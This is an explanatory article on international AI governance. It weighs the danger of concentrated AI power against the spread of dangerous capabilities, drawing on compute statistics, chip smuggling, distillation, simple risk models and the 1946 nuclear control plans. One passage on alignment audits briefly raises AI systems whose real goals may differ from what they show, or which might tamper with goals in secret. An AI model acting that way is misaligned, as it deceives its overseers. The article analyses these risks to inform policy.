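# International AI governance against both monopoly control and uncontrolled spread

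## The two dangers and the tension between them

International AI governance is the set of agreements, institutions and technical arrangements through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of the argument about it concerns two opposite political dangers. The first, usually called concentration, is that one state, company or small group could gain control of the most capable AI and dominate everyone else. The second, usually called proliferation, is that abilities that can cause mass harm could spread to so many people and organisations that nobody could stop their misuse. The subject is hard because the obvious remedy for each danger looks a lot like the other danger. For example, a government that restricts access to powerful AI to prevent misuse leaves it in the hands of a few.

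*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, most of it from specialised chips. Training produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot undo the release, because people who downloaded the weights can keep their copies. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and *superintelligence* means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

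### Concentration

Concentration means control of the most capable AI by so few people, companies or states that others cannot check them. Courts can check them by ordering them to stop, rivals by matching what they do, parliaments by cutting their budgets, and staff by refusing to carry out instructions. The degree of concentration depends on how far these checks have stopped working.

Ordinary market dominance becomes concentration of power when a firm's AI gives it the means to defeat or bypass its regulator. A firm that sold four fifths of the world's AI subscriptions could overcharge its customers and squeeze its suppliers, but a regulator could still fine it or break it up under competition law, and customers could switch to a slightly worse product. The literature often fails to separate the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats an oligopoly of five companies in foundation models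 (the large models on which others build applications) and state control through surveillance as two forms of one problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "power centralization" broadly enough to include unequal shares of AI's benefits. These are real complaints, but a world could have very unequal benefits and still have working checks on power.

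Power can become concentrated in a state, a company, or a small group inside either. A *state* can dominate other states while its own institutions stay intact and its citizens still vote freely. A *company* can become more powerful than the government that is supposed to regulate it. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen without a coup. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, that government would lose its economic reason to look after its citizens, who at present work and pay taxes. A *small group inside* a state or company can also take control of the whole organisation. The argument for worrying about this last case is that leaders of large organisations now need the cooperation of their workers, and would not need it if AI systems did the work. Hadshar notes that the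 Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

These cases need separate treatment because a measure against one may not prevent another, and can make it more likely. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but, in Hadshar's account, may make it easier for officials to do so. A treaty that divided advanced AI evenly among five states would not protect the citizens of a member state where three people control that state's entire share.

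### Proliferation

Proliferation means the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to actors whom nobody can effectively oversee or deter. A capability is dangerous if it could cause mass harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Putting a language tutor on every phone is beneficial diffusion rather than proliferation, because the capability is not dangerous. A licensed laboratory's use of a virus-design model is not proliferation either if the laboratory is effectively supervised.

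Writers sometimes use "proliferation" more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two reasons for limiting it: rogue or incautious actors could cause artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks, and foreign adversaries could erode the lead of American companies. The second reason is about national advantage. A rival state that guards its models well and responds to deterrence may not be a proliferation problem, and people who mainly fear concentration might welcome it as a second holder of advanced AI.

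Useful AI capabilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones in practice, because the same weights often provide both. A model that finds software flaws helps both programmers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question whether developers can train highly capable models that nobody can later adapt to dangerous tasks. Proliferation can also happen without open weights. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), many harms come less from openness than from availability and capability, and widely available proprietary models also enable misuse at scale. An open release should therefore be judged by how much risk it adds to what people can already do.

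### How a cure for one feeds the other

In the TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) describes the dilemma as a choice between "Let It Rip" and "Lock It Down". Under the first, society open-sources and deregulates AI, so that every business, every developing country and every 16-year-old gets the latest models. Harris expects this to cause chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, more hacking of critical infrastructure and new biological dangers. Under the second, a few trusted organisations develop AI under heavy regulation, and the probable result is dystopia, with unprecedented wealth and power held by a few companies or a state that can watch everyone. Harris proposes a narrow path on which responsibility matches power at every level. This is more a criterion than a design, although the talk names some modest first steps, including product liability rules and whistleblower protection.

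Restricting a dangerous capability can concentrate power in those who are exempt from the restriction and those who enforce it. Any ban exempts somebody, if only the body that tests for the capability, and those exempt then have a capability that others lack. Enforcing the ban takes inspectors, access to data centres and perhaps surveillance of individuals, and these powers can be used for other purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the owner of controls built into AI chips could use them to suppress a commercial competitor, watch legitimate research or deny computing power for political reasons. If one vendor or one country owned the controls, they could recreate the imbalance of power that they were meant to limit.

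A government or company that releases a model to break a monopoly can't later withdraw it from anyone, and the release may not break the monopoly. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* warns that selective openness can help a company set technical standards and steer innovation without giving up much control. For example, a developer could publish last year's model, which can already help an attacker, and keep this year's far better one to itself. Dangerous capabilities would then have spread, and the developer would still have its lead. Harris drew centralised and decentralised AI as two axes of a graph rather than two ends of one line, which seems right because both dangers can be high at once.

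Researchers divide roughly along this line. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers from the AI safety and AI ethics communities, found that safety researchers tend to approach openness in terms of misuse, while ethics researchers tend to focus on who controls AI and who can afford it. The main disagreement remained how much central control is justified, and technical answers were still missing.

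### Counting the holders

A simple calculation shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose *n* holders have a dangerous capability, and each independently has the same yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. Each gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 0.1%, the results are as follows.

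| Independent holders | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Holders who are each quite safe become collectively unsafe once there are enough of them, and their combined yearly risk passes one half at about 693 holders. Risk also accumulates over time. Even five careful holders reach a risk of nearly one in ten over two decades, so keeping the number small delays the danger but does not remove it. This is a clear and strong argument for restriction, but several things are missing from it.

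One is defence. If vaccines, software patches and policing stop nine attempts in ten, *p* falls to 0.01% and the yearly chance for 1,000 holders drops from 63% to 9.5%. Wide access may help build such defences, since the people who maintain the world's software can fix more flaws when they have good tools to find them. In that case *p* may fall as *n* rises. How far it falls will depend on the capability, because fixing a flaw in a program is usually quicker than vaccinating a population.

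The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. If all 1,000 holders ran the same model with the same hidden flaw, the yearly chance of a failure would stay at 0.1%, but any failure would hit all 1,000 at once. Other kinds of dependence raise the risk. An attack by one group can give others the idea, and states that race each other may take less care over safety, so two rivals who fear each other could be more dangerous than a hundred holders who don't feel threatened.

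The formula counts misuse, and its largest omission is the risk that some holder uses its position to dominate everyone else. A capability held by one in a thousand people gives each of them little leverage over the rest, but the same capability held by only five may give each of the five a great deal. If the yearly chance of domination, *q*, were 10% with five holders (again an invented number), the total yearly risk would be about 10.4%, nearly all of it from domination. Nobody knows the real value of *q*. It presumably falls as the number of holders grows, but it must also depend on what the holders can do to check each other.

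### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case against uncontrolled spread in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main counterfactual example, "easy nukes", anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs are hard to make because they need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom considers that luck.

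The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

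- States have limited capacity for preventive policing: they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

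Bostrom thinks it plausible that the residual is larger than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Deterrence does not work on them. Persuading some of them would reduce the risk only slightly, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. If it might let an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone, halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, since in many of those cases a handful of people could still cause a catastrophe.

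But the paper also describes a danger that arises when only a few powerful states hold a technology. In a "safe first strike", unlike with easy nukes, the technology gives those states a strong incentive to attack before they are attacked, and ordinary motives are enough to cause disaster. The paper includes artificial intelligence among the possible future sources of this danger.

Bostrom concludes that general protection against such technologies would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He sketches the policing as a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones and AI flags suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. These measures against proliferation could also concentrate power. Bostrom concedes that such surveillance could help despots and that a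 captured world government might permanently end political progress. As far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, the governance could even come from one superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom does not judge whether the protection is worth these risks, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making easy-nukes scenarios more likely and stressed the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. The disagreement is partly about an empirical question, whether the cost of destruction is falling faster than the cost of protection.

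### Anarchy, hierarchy and the corridor between

If a world government can fail as badly as the anarchy it replaces, the choice Bostrom describes may be badly framed. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Deudney argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy, the absence of authoritative order, and hierarchy, which is order through subordination. He considers the two fundamentally alike because neither adequately restrains violence against people. Other people can kill you under anarchy, and your own government can under hierarchy. As technology extends the reach of weapons, the area within which people can destroy one another grows, and so does the area that needs restraint, which in the nuclear age is the whole planet.

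Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the parts restrain each other. His earlier article *The Philadelphian system* (1995) offers the United States from 1787 to 1861 as a historical example: a union of states that was neither a single centralised state nor a set of independent powers. That period ended in civil war, so the example is also evidence that such an order can break down. In a 2008 review of *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Takashi Inoguchi objected that Deudney reconstructs a Western tradition and plays down similar ideas elsewhere. He also objected that the book does not make clear how the world would get to a mutually restraining government without the violence and rigid hierarchy that the theory sets out to avoid. The second objection is the more serious one for AI governance, because states would have to build the restraints while some of them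 are already ahead.

Deudney writes about security among and within states generally. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply a similar idea to AI inside a single country. They borrow it from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are roughly matched in strength. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it suppresses society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. New technology can push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Bullock et al. use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do what skilled people do across a wide range of mental work, and such AI could push in both directions.

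Bullock and colleagues see the falling cost of surveillance as a push towards despotism. AI that monitors every camera feed could punish every minor offence, even though laws are written on the assumption that officers will sometimes overlook them. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions without stopping, as human drivers often do. Automated officials could also replace civil servants whose judgement and loyalty to the public now limit what a leader can do. The same tools could instead push towards an absent state if citizens and private groups used them to build opaque financial structures or false identities, flood government agencies with the activity of billions of AI agents, and organise insurgencies. Whether the state or these groups gain more power may depend on who adopts the technology faster.

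The argument rests on historical analogy and on current uses of AI in government, and it gives no way to measure where the corridor's edges are. It also covers only one society at a time, though a state can be well inside its corridor at home and still dominate its neighbours. Still, it adds a point missing from both Bostrom and the formula, which is that capacity on one side is dangerous mainly when the other side cannot counter it.

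### A trade-off, or a question of terms?

If the tension were a strict trade-off, every reduction in proliferation would increase concentration. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) provides the best available test of a narrower version, using a mathematical model of whom a developer delays by withholding an AI model that can both attack and defend. Well-resourced adversaries can steal weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign substitute, while many defenders cannot. In the baseline case, an adversary needs 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and a defender needs 1.43. On those figures, about 61% of such adversaries would have the capability after one year of restriction, compared with only 50% of defenders. Restriction would then have widened the gap between strong and weak actors while doing little about the strongest attackers.

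Opportunistic misusers have few other ways to get a model's capabilities, so a public release gives them nearly the full benefit. Commey stresses that release can narrow the gap between privileged and ordinary actors while raising total risk. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of cases, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, since the inputs are illustrative, and a wider range of assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. The finding that the ranking changes with the circumstances still holds. Neither "fewer holders are safer" nor the opposite rule is right across the whole range.

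Some measures reduce both dangers. Hadshar gives the example of alignment audits, which inspect what goals a model really has and make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with those goals in secret. Better security at a laboratory can prevent theft of the weights and stop insiders from altering a model for their own ends. Where wide release is unsafe, developers can share their best systems with several trusted bodies, such as a legislature and outside auditors, so that no one actor is far ahead of the rest.

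Other proposals divide up what it means to "hold" AI. Different parties can possess the weights, have permission to run the model, set its rules and have the power to switch it off, whereas the formula treats a holder as someone who has the whole capability. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips on which one state could run another's model without being able to inspect or copy it. The developer could not revoke access, but its safeguards would stay in place. The receiving state would gain a capability that its partner could not withdraw as political leverage, and the weights would not spread. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes dividing authority over AI much as a federal constitution divides authority. Its proposals include independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, expiry dates on any decision-making power given to AI, and publicly owned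 AI infrastructure so that states and citizens do not depend entirely on companies.

The tension is therefore real, but reducing one danger doesn't always increase the other by the same amount. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, because the consequences depend on accountability, on whether people can contest decisions, and on who holds authority in practice. The formula gives the same 0.5% for five governments whether or not they can inspect one another's systems and block one another's misuse, even though that ability affects the danger.

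Even good terms have limits, however. Somebody has to write and enforce them, and whoever controls the chips or the inspectorate has a new kind of power. For some capabilities, the number of holders will also still matter, whatever the terms. If a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions and no defence were ready, a thousand independent holders would be too many under any contract. Cutting that number to a few would leave the problem of stopping those few from ruling everyone else.

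## How concentrated AI is and how fast it spreads

Researchers can roughly measure how few organisations have the means to build the best AI and how soon others catch up. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given stock of hardware. Analysts convert a chip to this unit by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The comparisons are approximate because peak speed leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect how well hardware runs large models.

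### Shares by country

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. These figures come from a count of large AI chip clusters as of May 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The count covered only a sample. The blueprint's chart adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world total at 17.1 million.

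Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used a broader method, which follows chips through customs records and adds those China makes for itself. By that measure, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% in China. The two methods count different things, so the lower Chinese share is not evidence of a decline. Estimates of the ratio between the two countries also vary, from five to one in the blueprint to about seven to one in the customs data and roughly ten to one in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

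China's share is the least certain of these numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in third countries, so a chip's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it.

### Companies and chip makers

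Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. These estimates cover the chips of five large makers and miss some owners, but the gap is far too wide for these omissions to explain it.

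The five rent much of their hardware to customers, including laboratories that compete with them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and that the top laboratories did not yet use most of the world's compute. Their share is rising because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. For now, a laboratory that wanted to dominate everyone else would need the continued cooperation of the companies that rent it hardware. That check would weaken if laboratories owned their data centres.

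The supply chain behind the chips is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI found that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Earlier in the chain, only a handful of suppliers make the lithography machines that print the finest circuits and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*.

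Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI forecasts that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

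### Horinger and Colossus 2

The size of the largest single sites matters because a big training run is easier in one place. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it using satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat those units could remove, then used that to estimate electrical power. They excluded one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI chips. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

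The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that interval is about an eighth of the American site. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so by this measure Horinger is about two years behind.

One site is a poor guide to a whole country, and Horinger is no longer the largest Chinese site on Epoch's list. A December 2026 update to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* put the capacity of that campus, also in Inner Mongolia, at 108,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a tenth of Colossus 2's, and projected 341,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months, so if both trends continued, the Chinese site would triple in size and still have only a little over a tenth of the largest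 site's capacity.

### Smuggled and rented chips

American export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China, and smuggling is the main way to get the chips themselves into the country anyway. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes mostly from indictments and journalism. Estimates by the think tank CNAS and by ChinaTalk are somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch's range.

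The median estimate of smuggled chips is about a third of all the AI compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. If the non-smuggled part of that total is right, smuggled chips could make up 18% to 55% of China's AI compute. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap of about $3 billion consistent with smuggling, though it isn't proof.

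Smuggling on this scale matters a great deal to China but adds little to the world total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. American export rules generally permit such rentals, with some restrictions, so Chinese developers can use more compute than China contains.

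### How far behind the followers are

The gap between leaders and followers is much smaller in models than in chips. It is commonly measured as the number of months between a leading model first reaching a certain score on a test and a follower matching it, so the result depends on the test. Abecassis and colleagues report that some open-weight models nearly matched closed models in certain capabilities after only three months, but that released open models in general trailed by more than six.

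Estimates of the American lead in AI from late 2026 mostly concern Chinese laboratories, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it might reach nine months. But Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated China and a group of countries around the G7 as level in AI models in August, with that group dominant in chips and cloud computing. Both the estimated lead and the level rating could be right if a nine-month-old model is good enough for most customers.

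All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Suppose a laboratory used its best model internally for six months before releasing it, and a rival matched the public version nine months later. If the rival released its own model at once, the real lead would be 15 months, but the published figure would be nine. Outsiders cannot correct for this because they don't know how long laboratories hold models back or how capable those models are. The lag is also a poor guide to particular dangers. An open-weight model could be a year behind in programming but only a month behind in virology, and an average over many tests would not show the difference.

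### Cheaper training

Followers can catch up with less hardware partly because training keeps getting more efficient. Developers find better algorithms, clean their data and design models that waste fewer calculations, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected estimates of how fast this compute requirement falls, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After two years, a training run that needed 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one.

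The estimates probably differ so much partly because developers have to choose how to define "the same capability". Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These results do not show that the small model can do everything the large one can.

Chinese laboratories have a particular reason to look for such savings because they are short of compute. Chan described several in written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek developed a less compute-intensive form of attention, the operation by which a model relates each word to the others, and the company Z.ai adopted it. Once one laboratory publishes a gain, the others can soon use it, including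 those with far more chips.

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone who gets hold of the weights can therefore use the model without paying to train it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights, using a technique called *distillation*. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely use distillation to make small versions of their own models, and the dispute is about rivals who do it without permission.

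The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. If this is right, selling access to a model spreads its abilities to competitors even when the weights stay secret. But Chan's examples show that Chinese laboratories have also made real technical advances of their own, and how much of the progress comes from each source is unknown.

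In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) describes how the US government and American laboratories acted in November 2026 against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. If Chinese models now fall further behind, that will suggest they depended on at least one of the three, but not which one, because the restrictions came at the same time.

### American companies on Chinese models

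The same congressional investigation gives concrete examples of how open-weight models spread through an economy. The two committees' Republican chairmen published its findings in November 2026, drawing on hearings, classified briefings and information from three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The article also reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

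Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Sales figures therefore leave out almost all adoption of this kind, and the committees concluded that much of it is hard to track. This makes revenue an unreliable measure of concentration. Epoch found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned from AI, but the Chinese firms' models may have well over a tenth of the use.

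The investigation is better evidence of diffusion than of proliferation, and three companies are not a representative sample. The chairmen worried mainly about dependence. They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great public expense. They also said that China was deliberately using open release to make other countries reliant on it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. However, the developer cannot recall the weights, so its leverage comes mainly from future versions.

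### Why both trends can hold at once

The same gain in efficiency can contribute to both concentrated hardware and rapid spread. For example, suppose one leader has 1,000 units of training compute, ten developers have 100 each, a hundred have 10 each and a thousand have 1 each. A dangerous model takes 1,000 units to train, so at first only the leader can build it. Efficiency then improves 3-fold a year, the bottom of Barnett's range, and nobody buys more chips.

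| Year | Units needed for the dangerous model | Developers able to train it | Leader's compute, in year-0 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 37 | 11 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 111 | 243,000 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1,111 | about 2.2 million |

After seven years, all 1,111 developers can build the original model. If each had the 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe assumed in the earlier calculation, the combined risk would rise from 0.1% to about 67% a year. At a 60-fold yearly gain, all of them could build it within about 20 months. A fixed legal limit on training compute would lose its effect at the same speed.

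The leader can train a system that would have needed over 2,000 times its original compute. It still has 10 times as much compute as its nearest rivals and 1,000 times as much as the smallest. Misuse depends mainly on a system's absolute level of ability, while domination depends more on what the leader can do that others can't. If some ability far beyond today's would let its first holder overpower the rest, greater efficiency would let the leader reach it sooner.

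But efficiency also shortens the time for which the leader has that ability to itself. If the leader has *R* times a follower's compute, and the effective compute of both (hardware multiplied by efficiency) grows *G*-fold a year, the follower's lag in years is

lag = ln *R* / ln *G*.

If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch found for the computing power of new chip sales, the sevenfold American advantage in compute amounts to a lag of about 12 months with a 3-fold gain in efficiency (*G* = 7.5) and under 5 months with a 60-fold gain (*G* = 150). The reported lead of six to nine months falls between the two. A large gap in hardware is therefore compatible with a small gap in time, even without any copying.

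A short lag is not necessarily reassuring, because more can happen in each month when progress is faster. A nine-month lead means about 4.5 times as much effective compute at the slower rate and 43 times as much at the faster one. The formula also assumes that leader and follower use the same share of their chips for training and learn of every improvement at the same time. Secret algorithms would lengthen the lag, and distillation would shorten it. Extra compute may also bring diminishing benefits. If so, followers would nearly match the leader's ability while still far behind in hardware, and efficiency would add much more to proliferation than to concentration.

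Even if everyone had the same model weights, those with more compute could still run more AI. RAND makes this argument by treating AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the available chips. If one copy of a model needs eight H100-equivalents, a small group with eight such chips can run one copy, while Colossus 2 can run about 140,000. One copy may be enough to help with an attack, but replacing the workforce of a company or a government would take a great many. Giving everyone the same weights would therefore leave much of the difference in power in place. It may even bring more business to the owners of the hardware. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread.

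## How nuclear energy was governed against the same two dangers

In 1946 nuclear technology was concentrated but could spread quickly, much like AI now. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and its advisers expected that monopoly to fade within five to twenty years. Governments first discussed handing every dangerous nuclear activity to one international body, but the talks collapsed within months. In 1968 they settled for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their bombs while the other members promised never to acquire any.

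### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best known. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is commonly called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They concluded unanimously that the obvious plan of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check would not work.

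Peaceful and military nuclear programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what the operators intended. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that separates uranium by diffusion, and those inspectors would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the instruments. Few good scientists would want the job, and inspectors who did no research might fail to recognise a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. Any state that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

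The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run everything dangerous and license most of the rest. They considered an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium used in bombs), and building the weapon.

| Activity | Who could carry it out |
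|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium, and making and extracting plutonium | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Power reactors running on "denatured" fuel | States and companies, with a licence, leased fuel and frequent visits |
| Small research reactors and reactors for medical isotopes | States and companies, with a licence and little inspection |
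| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone |

This division would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

The weakest part was the denatured fuel, which the Authority would mix with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants knew that a state could reverse the process, but thought it would need two or three years to turn one power reactor's fuel into a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible, though people believed it was at the time.

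The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, because it could not defend them against their host governments. Suppose it had twelve plants, each making enough material for ten bombs a year. If all twelve were in one country, that country's government could seize them and make 120 bombs a year while everyone else made none. With three plants in each of four countries, a government that seized its own three could make 30 bombs a year, and the other three hosts could respond by making 90 between them.

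This arrangement reduced the danger of domination by putting the means of making bombs in more places. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized a plant. In the example, four countries would be a year or less from a bomb, and countries without plants would depend on the four to restrain one another.

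The consultants gave less attention to the danger that the Authority itself could become too powerful. They wanted to leave as much research and industry as possible in national and private hands, and suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority much as committees of the US Congress control budgets and investigate agencies. They left the details to later negotiators. The Authority would have had at most a token military guard, which would have limited its ability both to enforce the rules and to abuse them.

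### What Baruch changed, and why the Soviet Union refused

Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made the American delegate, presented the official proposal in June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country could use its veto to escape it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. According to *Time*'s *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately criticised the veto clause as unrealistic. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the veto was probably worthless in practice, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been war. If so, Baruch made agreement harder and gained very little.

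The order of the steps probably mattered more. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when a full system of control was working, while the Authority would survey the world's uranium early on. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both immediately. The United States could then have abandoned the plan. This imbalance was already present in the earlier proposal by Barnard and colleagues, which put raw materials first and left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

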